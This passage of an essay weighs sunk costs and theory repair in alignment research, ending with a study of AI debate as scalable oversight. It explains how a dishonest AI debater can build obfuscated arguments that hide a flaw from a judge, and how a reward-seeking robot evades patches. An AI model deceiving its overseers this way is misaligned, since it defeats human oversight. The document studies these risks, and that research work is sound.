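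Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's materials into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people, who gave more to programmes that had done well. Who had chosen the programmes made no detectable difference. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists this study as a failed replication and one other as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found "partial support" for Staw.

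The Polish study left out a step in which Staw had asked the students who made the first decision to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues dropped this step because they thought it mixed the effects of commitment with those of thinking harder about the material. But researchers justify their proposals in writing all the time, so the missing step may be the part of Staw's experiment that most resembles their situation.

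Experiments with real choices don't agree either. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a better one. Twenty-three per cent kept the worse lottery, and only about a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own. But Białek and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the same people showed the usual bias in imaginary scenarios and the opposite bias in their behaviour.

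Researchers' sunk costs are largely mental effort, and the evidence that mental effort creates a sunk-cost effect is especially weak. According to Bogdanov (2026), direct replications failed to reproduce an earlier finding of the effect, and psychologists now dispute whether it occurs reliably.

People may also continue something because of the effort others have put into it. Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 participants on how people respond to their own and other people's sunk costs. In one case, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. A student might keep working on a supervisor's framework for much the same reason.

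Sunk-cost bias also has limits. In an experiment by McCain (1986), 100 business students first put more money into a failing investment but later cut back, and they escalated less when they had other investments to choose from. It is therefore reasonable to suspect sunk-cost bias in a research group, but the experimental results are too inconsistent for us to assume it.

### When past effort does count

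Three years of work leave a team with skills, code and knowledge of what fails, which can make some future work faster. In the worked example, the team already knows the mathematics it needs to continue, but not what it would need to switch. Under the rule, the team can count this advantage, but only for the work it will save from now on. For example, if anyone could replace a program in a week, having it saves the team a week of work, even if it took a year to write.

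A funder may reasonably decide differently from the team. If another group already knows the new mathematics, the funder can pay that group 4 for a 60 per cent chance of success. That is worth 2, while paying the original team to continue is worth 1. The funder can therefore be right not to pay the original team, even if the team would be right to continue if somebody paid for it. A participant in *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an online discussion among effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money), also thought that the best decisions for founders and funders could differ.

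Past effort can also be evidence about the chance of success. Arkes and Blumer discuss someone who has waited a long time for a bus and wonders whether to take a taxi. If the buses are running, the next one is closer than it was at the start, so waiting may still make sense. After two hours, though, it is more likely that no bus is coming. Similarly, a long and fruitless search for a proof could mean that the proof is closer or that there isn't one. It helps to decide beforehand what would count as a reason to stop, as Christiano has partly done for ARC.

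Stopping may damage a team's reputation for finishing what it starts, and this future loss counts like any other. If switching would lose the team 1.5 in trust, the value of switching in the first version of the example falls from 2 to 0.5, and the team should continue. The philosopher Ryan Doody (2019) defends honouring sunk costs on similar grounds. He argues that changing course can reveal that our plans have gone badly, and that people who depend on others' willingness to work with them can reasonably want to hide this.

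Doody may be right about what is rational for the person, but his argument is a poor guide for research. Colleagues and funders need to know when a plan has gone badly, and a team that hides this harms them to protect itself. Quitting also doesn't always look bad. The effective altruists' discussion began with a complaint that their community celebrates quitting too much, and one charity's announcement of its closure had received 538 points of "karma", the forum's measure of approval.

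The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2004) makes a more basic objection to the rule. People often care whether their past sacrifices were in vain, and what they do now can affect whether they were. Kelly sees nothing irrational in acting to redeem those sacrifices. Suppose our team would value redeeming its three years at 4, in addition to the 10 that the result is worth, and that only success with the old component would redeem them. Continuing is then worth 0.3 × 14 − 2 = 2.2, slightly more than switching.

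Kelly is probably right that such a preference isn't an error of reasoning. But it belongs to the people who made the sacrifice, and a funder who wants AI to be safe has no obvious reason to pay to satisfy it. The preference may not even favour continuing. If the old component helps somebody else's approach, the team's years of work were not in vain, even if the team has moved on.

### Do alignment researchers have this bias?

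Most of the evidence is what researchers say about themselves and one another. A good example is a 2026 exchange about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, which covers questions such as how a perfectly rational agent should act when others can predict its choices. Richard Ngo, who works on agent foundations, had published a critical history of alignment research in which he called agent foundations the only subfield that consistently aims at deep scientific progress.

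One reply came from an early contributor to agent foundations, who had found the main result of a paper on how computer programs can cooperate by proving facts about each other. The contributor doubts that the field has much connection to the alignment of the AI systems now under development, calls it "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, and leaves others to decide whether it deserves money or prestige. After years of work, this person had a good opportunity to claim that the work mattered for AI safety and didn't take it. The contributor still loves doing the work, and continuing for that reason is consistent with the rule because enjoyment is a future benefit.

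Others defended the field's value. When a sceptic suggested that intelligence is probably too complicated for elegant theories like those of physics, one reply was that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. Like Shimi's examples from history, these are all successes. Another commenter pointed out that only a few people have seriously looked for such a theory, while enormous effort has gone into improving deep learning. Whether or not these two arguments are right, they concern what further work might achieve rather than the years already spent.

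A participant conceded that most people don't expect agent foundations to produce anything as powerful as expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty, but said that the field's leading researchers do expect it and can see the path most clearly. They may be right, but they have also invested the most, and people who saw no path had good reason to leave or never to join. This defence is harder to judge because we would find confident veterans whether the cause was expertise, sunk costs or the departure of everyone else. The same problem affects the dispute at ARC between Matolcsi, who left, and his more hopeful colleagues who stayed.

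Ngo acknowledges that readers might suspect him of "talking my book", but says he was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety and took it up only two years ago. A long attachment can't explain his view, though a recent one might contribute to it. Some researchers have cut back their own work after bad results, as a Google DeepMind team did with sparse autoencoders, tools for interpreting a model's internal activity. These cases show that alignment researchers can resist the bias, but not how many do, because people who speak up in public discussions aren't a random sample and may not know their own motives.

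Nobody seems to have measured the bias in this field. A training programme could test for it by randomly assigning willing newcomers to one of two agendas, much as the theatre experiment randomly assigned ticket prices. A year later, it could ask all of them to forecast specific results for both agendas. People might be more optimistic about their own agenda because of bias or because of what they learned by working on it. Comparing the forecasts with the actual results would help to separate the two, since knowledge should make forecasts more accurate and bias should make them systematically too optimistic.

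It isn't clear that researchers give up too late more often than too early. The writer who opened the effective altruists' discussion worried that people were abandoning long shots because of early setbacks. Someone well placed to judge the charities started through an incubator called AIM replied with the opposite view. This person expected that closing the bottom two of every six charities after two years, and moving their staff and money to the top two, would do far more good. That would roughly double AIM's rate of closures. Both views are impressions from a neighbouring community, and neither writer could check how the closed projects would have done.

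### Judging a component when the motive is suspect

Even if we knew that a researcher was keeping a component to save face, the component could still be useful. The researcher's recommendation would be weaker evidence for it, but wouldn't count against it. Suppose we start out thinking the component is as likely to be useful as not. An impartial researcher might recommend 90 per cent of useful components and 10 per cent of useless ones, so a recommendation should raise our estimate from 50 to 90 per cent. A researcher anxious to save face might recommend 90 per cent of useful components and 60 per cent of useless ones, so a recommendation should raise our estimate only to 60 per cent. If the researcher would recommend the component no matter what, our estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

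People who attend a play to get their money's worth don't make the play any worse, and we can still ask someone else whether it was good. The motive behind a component matters most when the only evidence for it depends on the researcher's own judgement, such as which tests to report or what another year of work would achieve. It matters much less when outsiders can run the tests themselves, just as Heawood could check Kempe's proof without knowing why Kempe believed it.

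Past effort can bias critics too. Someone who has spent years calling an agenda hopeless may be slow to notice when part of it works. The early contributor's modesty makes their opinion of agent foundations more credible, but the theorem about cooperating programs still holds if its proof is correct, and someone else may find a use for it that its discoverer doesn't expect.

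## How can a real improvement be told from a change that only protects the idea?

When an idea fails, its defenders can nearly always change it so that the failure no longer counts against it. Some of these changes are real improvements, and others only make the idea harder to refute. We can't tell which from the defenders' motives, so we have to examine the change itself. Philosophers of science have argued about how to do this since the 1930s.

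### Popper's complaint

Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory should make risky predictions. He admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted that the sun bends passing starlight by a definite amount, which could easily have turned out false. *Heads I win, tails you lose* (2015) gives the predicted angle for light that just grazes the sun as 1.75 seconds of arc, or about a two-thousandth of a degree. Astronomers could check this only during a total eclipse, when stars close to the sun become visible. If they had found no bending in 1919, the theory would have been in serious trouble.

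Popper objected to changing a claim after contrary evidence appears so that it can no longer be refuted. Suppose someone claims that all swans are white, and a traveller brings home a black one. The claimant could reply that the bird isn't a swan because real swans are white, but then no bird could count against the claim. Popper called such a change ad hoc, meaning that it removes the conflict with the evidence and has no other testable consequence. The claimant could instead reply that the bird is covered in soot, which may be implausible, but anyone can test it by washing the bird.

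It isn't always obvious whether a change is testable, and a critic who calls one untestable may simply not have thought of the test. In the late nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the ether, but Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving bodies shrink slightly, which would hide the effect. Popper used this as an example of an ad hoc change, but Imre Lakatos points out in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) that FitzGerald's version was testable and that later experiments refuted it. Popper accepted the correction but replied that the suggestion was nevertheless more ad hoc than Einstein's theory.

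### Why refutation isn't enough

Lakatos shared Popper's dislike of ad hoc changes but thought that a refutation alone is no reason to reject a theory. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968), he argues that a theory makes predictions only together with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work and whether anything is interfering. If a prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. He adds that every theory conflicts with some observations from the start, so scientists who rejected every refuted theory would have none left. They knew of observations that conflicted with Newton's theory when it replaced Descartes's, and of others that conflicted with Einstein's when it replaced Newton's.

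Lakatos therefore judges a series of theories, in which each version changes the last to deal with some problem and keeps whatever the evidence hasn't refuted. The series is theoretically progressive if each version predicts a new fact, meaning one that the previous version made unlikely or ruled out. It is empirically progressive if observations confirm some of these predictions. Lakatos calls a series progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. Every change has to add predictions, but they don't have to succeed immediately, and it is enough if some of them come true now and then.

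Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed an unknown planet to explain why a known planet's orbit differed from what Newton's theory predicted. In the 1840s, he proposed one to explain the orbit of Uranus and calculated where to look, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune about one degree from that place. In 1859, he proposed another, closer to the sun, to explain the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's theory explained Mercury's orbit without it. Neither proposal was ad hoc in Popper's sense, because each predicted a planet that astronomers could look for, and they could tell which was an improvement only by searching.

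### Prout's hypothesis

Lakatos's most useful example for judging salvage is an idea that seemed refuted for half a century. In 1815 the physician William Prout claimed that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, so the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Many measurements fitted badly, most famously chlorine's, at about 35.5. In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who had measured atomic weights with great care, concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation.

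Lakatos points out that Prout's claim was about pure elements, so the chlorine result contradicts it only if Stas's chlorine was pure. Stas had good reason to think it was, since he had used the best chemical methods of purification. But if those methods could not separate everything that needed separating, Prout could still be right.

The Swiss chemist Jean de Marignac made this defence at once. He accepted that Stas had measured exactly, but said that imperfect methods might explain the difference. In 1860 this was close to an excuse, because nobody could say what the impurity was or how to remove it, and an unknown impurity can explain any measurement. In 1886 William Crookes improved on this defence by suggesting that some atomic weights are averages, and he proposed specific theories of how the different atoms might be sorted. These theories could be tested and turned out to be false,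 although his guess about averages was right.

The solution came from the study of radioactivity. Around 1913 Frederick Soddy concluded that atoms of one element can have different masses and still behave alike in chemical reactions. These varieties are called isotopes. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a mass of about 35 and the rest have a mass of about 37, so the average is 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5.

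This sum is not evidence for isotopes, because equal numbers of atoms with masses of 35 and 36 would give the same average. The theory of isotopes was more than an excuse because it had other consequences. An instrument that sorts atoms by mass should find chlorine atoms with masses close to particular whole numbers and none at 35.5, and by 1920 Francis Aston had found them at 35 and 37. The theory also implied that lead formed by the decay of uranium should be lighter than ordinary lead, a prediction that wasn't needed to defend Prout's hypothesis. Theodore Richards confirmed it in 1914.

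Prout was right that atoms of different elements consist of the same few parts and that this makes their masses follow a simple pattern, but he was wrong about both the parts and the pattern. Atoms are not compounds of hydrogen atoms. The nucleus of the lighter chlorine isotope has 17 protons, which are hydrogen nuclei, but it also has 18 neutrons. Prout thought chlorine's atomic weight was exactly 36, and even the separate isotopes don't have weights that are whole multiples of hydrogen's. A nucleus has less mass than its parts would have separately, because energy leaves when they bind together, so an atom of the lighter isotope weighs only about 34.7 times as much as a hydrogen atom. The figures of 35 and 37 come from a modern scale based on carbon.

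Lakatos seems too generous to Prout's programme when he concludes that scientists never had a rational reason to eliminate it. By his own account, the decisive step was a side result of research in a distant field, and Prout's followers had never thought of physical methods such as powerful centrifuges. A chemist who gave up on Prout in 1860 to work on something else probably lost very little. Lakatos is more convincing when he says that the search for pure elements would have been worthwhile even if Prout's idea had been baseless, because it led chemists to better methods of purification.

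### Earning a defence

The psychologist Paul Meehl accepted that scientists may defend a theory by changing the assumptions around it, but he didn't think every theory deserves this. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he says a theory should first have "money in the bank", meaning a record of risky predictions that came true. For example, a weather theory deserves no credit for predicting rain next April. It deserves some for naming the five days on which rain falls, and much more for giving the amount on each day, because a false theory would be very unlikely to get these right. Near misses can also count if the prediction was precise enough.

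We can see why an earlier record matters by using probabilities to divide the blame for a failed test, an approach that Dorling (1982) defends in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*. Suppose a chemist is 90 per cent sure of Prout's hypothesis and 60 per cent sure that the chlorine is pure, and treats the two questions as independent. The result of 35.5 rules out the case in which both are true. Three cases remain, with these starting probabilities:

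- Prout is right and the chlorine is impure: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.
- Prout is wrong and the chlorine is pure: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.
- Prout is wrong and the chlorine is impure: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

If the measurement is equally likely in all three cases, the chemist should now be 0.36 ÷ 0.46 = 78 per cent sure that Prout is right, but only 13 per cent sure that the chlorine is pure. A colleague who started only 30 per cent sure of Prout should drop to 15 per cent and still give the chlorine about an even chance of being pure. The first chemist can reasonably look for the impurity, while the second would do better to look for another theory. But the first chemist needs a good reason for starting at 90 per cent, and successful predictions are the kind of reason Meehl has in mind.

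Few alignment proposals have a record like this. Most concern AI systems that don't exist yet, and critics often find the flaw before the proposal has produced any predictions. By Meehl's standard, such a proposal hasn't earned an elaborate defence. Its components can still be considered as new ideas, which need no record because there is no failure to excuse.

### How long to wait

Lakatos thought scientists should shelter a young programme from powerful rivals for a while, and he allowed an old one to recover after a series of defeats. Paul Feyerabend objected that this leaves the standard without force. He points out in his contribution to the 1970 volume that a degenerating series may be the start of a long advance, so we can act on the standard only if we set a time limit. But any limit invites the question "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos had criticised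 Popper for rejecting theories too quickly, and a time limit is open to the same criticism. Prout's case supports Feyerabend, since even a ninety-year limit would have been too short.

Lakatos partly answers this in the same volume, where he says that scientists should eliminate a programme when a rival explains its successes and also predicts more, and that tests often decide quite easily between two versions of one programme. He doesn't say there what to do when there is no good rival. In 1971 he explained that his standard is for judging a programme's record, not for deciding what scientists should work on. Scientists can rationally stay with a degenerating programme if they admit how badly it has done and how much they are risking, but journals may refuse their papers and funders may refuse them money.

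Feyerabend thought that a standard like this still forbids nothing, and he was right as far as individual scientists are concerned. But Lakatos's answer is more useful in alignment than in chemistry, because alignment researchers may have a deadline. Chemists could wait a century for the discovery of isotopes. If Shimi is right that 5 to 15 years are left, an alignment proposal that recovers after a century would be useless even if it was correct all along. A funder can therefore set a time limit without claiming that the idea is false.

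### Seven signs

These arguments and cases suggest seven signs that a change is a real improvement. Philosophers and psychologists of science proposed four of them, more or less directly. The other three are inferences from the cases and ordinary engineering practice.

| Sign | Origin |
|---|---|
| The researchers state the failure openly | Lakatos |
| The change answers the original objection | Inferred |
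| The changed part passes a test that did not shape the change | Popper and Lakatos |
| It beats a baseline | Inferred |
| The idea had earlier successes | Meehl |
| People with no stake in it use it | Inferred |
| The researchers set a stopping condition beforehand | Popper |

If researchers state a failure openly, other people can check whether the change deals with it. Lakatos thought even an ad hoc stopgap was harmless as long as scientists saw it as a problem and not as a solution. But admitting a failure is easy, and a group can do so and then carry on exactly as before. A lack of candour is not a reliable sign of a bad idea either. Prout denied that his hypothesis faced any exceptions, yet it was partly right.

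One way to answer an objection is to claim less. Lakatos imagines a physicist who says that all bodies obey Newton's laws except seventeen. The seventeen no longer contradict the theory, but the theory has gained nothing. A valuable change, by contrast, may leave the objection unanswered. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed a model of the atom in which electrons circle the nucleus in certain fixed orbits. According to the physics accepted at the time, the electrons should have lost energy and fallen into the nucleus, and Bohr just postulated that they don't. His model nevertheless predicted new series of lines in the spectrum of hydrogen, which physicists found in 1914, 1922 and 1924.

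Passing a test that did not shape the change is the best of the seven signs, because such a test is hard to pass by adjusting the idea to fit. The test can use a result that was already known. Bohr's model also gave the right formula for a series of hydrogen lines that Johann Balmer had described in 1885. According to Lakatos, Bohr hadn't heard of the formula when he wrote the first version of his model, so he couldn't have designed the model to produce it.

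Such a test can still mislead if it is too easy. Meehl reports that in a large sample, men and women gave detectably different answers to all but 43 of the 550 items on a personality questionnaire. A worthless theory which predicted that the sexes would differ on a given item would therefore be right 92 per cent of the time, and about 46 per cent of the time if it also predicted which sex would score higher. An alignment technique can have the same advantage when its new test is so similar to the old one that any method which passed the first would pass the second.

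Beating a baseline shows that the extra complication helps, but a promising idea may need time to do this. The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of atoms, lagged for decades behind a theory that described heat without mentioning atoms. It overtook that theory only in 1905, when Albert Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski used it to explain why tiny particles jiggle in water. A new method can also beat a baseline because its inventors spent far more time adjusting it than adjusting the baseline.

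Earlier successes misled Le Verrier. No theory had more of them than Newton's, and he had found Neptune himself, so it was reasonable, though wrong, to explain Mercury's orbit by another planet. A theory's record can also be hard to judge. Meehl (1990) argues in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* that ten factors distort the published evidence for weak theories in psychology. Their effects are usually large, work in opposite directions, and vary by unknown amounts, so counting successes and failures in the literature shows very little.

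People with no stake in an idea have no reason to overrate it, but they may use it because it is convenient or because everyone else does. Thousands of social scientists who had no part in inventing significance tests use them to support their theories. Meehl thought they should largely stop, because with enough data nearly any two things turn out to be related. Wide use also only shows that a component suits its users, who may want it for a different purpose from the one the original proposal promised to serve.

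For Popper, honesty required people to say precisely when they would give up their position. A stopping condition prevents them from waiting indefinitely, but they may choose the wrong one. Chemists who promised in 1815 to abandon Prout's hypothesis if careful work gave chlorine a fractional weight would have given it up long before isotopes explained the fraction. A condition can also be so lenient that nothing would ever meet it. But without one, people usually lose interest in an idea before anyone has refuted or confirmed it. Meehl (1978) complains in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* that most weak psychological theories end this way. When an alignment proposal does, the next group can't learn from it why the idea failed.

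Openness and stopping conditions are good evidence of how researchers are behaving, but an honest group can make a useless change. An independent test and a comparison with a baseline are evidence about the change itself, so we should usually believe them when the two kinds of evidence conflict. But a component can pass both the test and the comparison without answering the objection that made the original proposal fail.

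### Changes to ideas that make no predictions

Much alignment research consists of definitions, theorems and ways of posing a problem. These don't predict observations, so Lakatos's standard doesn't apply to them directly. But he began by studying mathematics, where people repair ideas without experiments, and one of his examples shows what can replace a prediction.

Leonhard Euler noticed in the eighteenth century that, for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces always seems to be 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame with a sloping front and back has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. A defender can reply that something with a hole through it isn't a proper solid. Lakatos calls this kind of move "monster-barring". It saves the formula the way the claimant saved the claim about white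 swans.

A better repair accounts for the holes. If a solid has h holes through it, and no single face has a hole in it, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 2 − 2h. This gives 2 for the cube and 0 for the frame. It also gives −2 for a frame with two openings, which played no part in the repair, and anyone can check that by building one and counting. A case that nobody considered when making the change can therefore test it, as a new observation would.

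We can judge Neyman's repair of ARC's matching sampling principle in the same way. He added a random input to close a loophole. The new version blocks that loophole, but this is no evidence in its favour, because he designed it to do so. Blocking loopholes that critics discovered later would be better evidence. Critics should choose the cases, because authors tend to think of cases that their own definition handles.

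Most of the other signs carry over to conceptual work with little or no change. The baseline becomes the simplest older definition that deals with the same cases, and the earlier successes become theorems that people have proved with the idea or confusions that it has cleared up. Openness, answered objections, disinterested users and stopping conditions stay the same. But a definition can show all seven signs and still not describe any AI system that people will build, so conceptual work usually supports weaker conclusions than a good experiment does.

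Some ideas are too general for any single observation to refute, such as Descartes's belief that nature works like a clock, in which things move only because other things push them. Lakatos would keep such an idea as long as it leads people to theories that make successful predictions. He would drop it once it had stopped doing so for a long time and a better idea was available. When Descartes's followers redescribed Newton's gravity as a kind of pushing, they predicted nothing new, and Lakatos dismisses the result as a linguistic exercise. A general account of deception in AI systems could pass his test by leading researchers to a successful experiment they wouldn't otherwise have thought of.

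### When one patch follows another

A series of changes to an idea can be a bad sign even if each change looks reasonable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regards the need for repeated patches as a warning. Suppose developers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera sees no mess. The robot throws a rug over the mess, so they penalise using rugs. It then pushes the mess behind the camera, so they penalise that too. Each patch blocks one trick, but the robot is still rewarded for what its camera sees. Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, because the system moves to the closest option that the patches still allow. He worries that patches will seem to work while a system is weak, then fail when it is capable enough to find options its developers never imagined.

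Repeated minor faults can quickly add up to strong evidence that a design is unsound. Suppose we think a design is as likely to be sound as not. Each thorough search has a 50 per cent chance of finding another minor fault if the design is sound, and always finds one if it is unsound. After one fault, the probability that the design is sound falls to 33 per cent. After five in a row, it is 1 in 33, or about 3 per cent, even if the developers have repaired every fault.

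Successful ideas also change repeatedly. Lakatos describes how Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed sun. He then let the sun move, added more planets, replaced the points with balls, set the balls spinning and included the planets' pull on one another. But Newton knew from the start that his first version was false. His theory required these changes, and he could foresee most of them. Lakatos contrasts such a programme with a patched-up series of unconnected changes, which he finds unsatisfactory even when some of its predictions come true. Yudkowsky largely agrees with him on this point.

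Yudkowsky's warning is harder to apply to ordinary software. Programmers fix thousands of unplanned and unconnected faults, and the program usually gets better because nothing in it searches for another way to fail. But when a program is under attack, the attacker looks for whatever the last patch missed. An AI system that searches for ways to get a high reward is more like the attacker. The warning is therefore strongest when something in the design keeps pushing towards the same kind of failure.

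The number of patches also depends on how hard people have looked for faults. A proposal with energetic critics will collect more patches than one that nobody reads, and a fault found on paper does no damage. It is more informative to ask whether the faults share a cause. In the early ELK proposals they did, because each proposal left room for the human simulator. Another penalty might have fixed the latest case, but there was little reason to expect it to fix the next one.

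## Was debate between AI systems repaired after a central flaw was found?

Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods meant to let people judge AI work that they couldn't check unaided. It is a good case for testing these signs because one of its three proposers helped find a serious flaw in it two years later, and another has since co-written two repairs.

### The original game

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through a zero-sum game. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. After training, developers can use the answers without running the debates.

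Irving and colleagues gave the example of two AI systems debating where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument about the two places, which each side has tried to turn in its own favour. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

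They also offered an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. For some problems, finding a solution may take impossibly long but checking one is quick, as with a sudoku. A judge with limited time can supervise a single system on these problems. If two systems debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

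Suppose one system says how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576. It must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. If its total is wrong, its count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. They divide that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

The opponent can pick the correct half only if it can count the primes there itself. Counting them is easy up to a million, but no known method could do it for numbers with hundreds of digits. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

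### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested the game with people as both debaters and judges, using physics questions. They found several ways for dishonest debaters to cheat, such as making a vague statement and deciding later what it meant, and changed the rules to stop them. The new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement, or a teammate if the debater was human. Barnes and Christiano then found a problem they couldn't fix.

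They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks some number X, and says that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors are. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again. Splitting every range in two 20 times would give about a million ranges, of which at most two contain a factor, so the judge will almost certainly end up checking a true statement.

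The honest debater could instead prove that the quick test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can reply that some step of the proof must be wrong, without saying which. The judge then hears the same complaint about both arguments, and almost every step that anyone checks is correct.

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They don't think the prime-number trick would cause much trouble, because the two arguments look very different, but the method is general. To defend a false claim F, a debater can choose a statement A that is as likely to be true as not, then assert both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of them false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest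 debater could build an argument with a similarly hidden flaw for every physics question they were studying. Kempe's proof shows that such a flaw can also be accidental.

In these cases lying is easier than refuting the lie, even for an opponent who knows it's false. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if the debaters can search it for a single flaw, or if its conclusion would be wrong only if it had many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. In terms of the analogy, they lowered their hopes for debate from PSPACE to MA, a much smaller class that is roughly the problems with an argument short enough for the debaters to write out in full.

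### Writing out the whole argument

The first repair came from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). In the simplest version, one system writes out every step of its reasoning in terms that a person could check. The other system names a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

This defeats the trick with RSA-2048, because a debater who had to write out the whole argument would need to rule out more than 10³⁰⁰ possible factors one by one, which is impossible. If an argument is short enough to write out, an honest opponent can go through it and find the flaw.

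The proposal is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. For a task that takes T steps and S units of memory, the debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T and the judge's to S log T. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is. If the task is to draft a contract, for example, a person might check only a few sentences, whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version for human judgements that vary at random, and a computer has checked the main theorem for that case.

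The proof holds only if the AI system can write down an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a discussion from 2024, explains why the system may be unable to do this. Its own reasoning may be short because it uses concepts that people lack, while the same reasoning in human terms may be far too long to write out. The debaters would then have to choose which parts of the long version to explore, and obfuscated arguments would become a problem again.

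A reader of the 2020 report had already suggested that both debaters write out detailed arguments first. The reply was that this would work only for arguments short enough to write down, which would not get beyond the complexity class MA. The 2023 repair therefore establishes what Barnes and Christiano thought was still possible, but does not recover what they had given up. It is still valuable because it turns a remark into a set of theorems and shows how few human judgements the task requires.

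### Asking for probabilities

The second repair tries to keep the short debates of the original proposal. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two systems different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how probable it thinks the answer is.
2. The prover divides its argument into subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them.
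3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high or too low, judged by what the new ones imply. It gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process with larger rewards. In the last round, a person's verdict takes the place of the new probabilities.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose a dishonest prover's claim depends on eight subclaims all being true, but one is false and neither system knows which. The estimator can say that the whole claim is false and that each subclaim has a 7/8 chance of being true. The prover then picks one subclaim for a person to check and says that 7/8 is too low. It gains 1/8 if the subclaim is true, which happens seven times out of eight, and loses 7/8 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing.

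Now suppose all eight subclaims are true and the prover knows it, but the estimator gives the same probabilities. The prover again says that 7/8 is too low, and this time it gains 1/8 whichever subclaim it picks, a small reward for honesty. If the argument had a million subclaims, the estimator could reject it by giving each a one-in-a-million chance of being false, and the prover would gain almost nothing for being right.

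This is why the proof requires a condition called stability. An argument is stable to degree ρ if a chance of error of at most ε in each subclaim causes a chance of error of at most ρε in the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on all three of its subclaims, ρ is 3. If all three are true but any two would be enough, ρ is 1.5, because the conclusion fails only if at least two subclaims fail together. To reject the conclusion outright in this second case, an estimator would have to give some subclaim at least a 2/3 chance of being false, and an honest prover would gain 2/3 by choosing that subclaim.

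The difference grows quickly with the number of rounds. An argument that splits into three at each of ten levels has 59,049 claims at the bottom. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ¹⁰, which is about 59,000 if every claim is necessary but only about 58 if two out of three are always enough. The new method therefore has no advantage over picking steps at random for an argument in which every step matters, such as a mathematical proof.

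### What the second proof leaves open

The theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover earns a positive reward on average, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. Second, whether or not the argument is stable, for any dishonest prover there is an estimator, needing not much more computing power, that limits what the prover can earn by lying.

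That is a real improvement on the original game because it changes which mistakes the judge makes. A dishonest prover can no longer benefit from a flaw that nobody can find. However, the protocol also rejects true arguments that are fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs, while using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

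The stable arguments are much the same as the robust ones that Barnes and Christiano said in 2020 could be trusted. Together, the two repairs give precise rules for the two kinds of argument that the original critics had exempted from their criticism. Whether the remaining arguments matter is an open question. A scientific conclusion may have several independent lines of support, but a plan for a safe AI system could fail because of one bad step.

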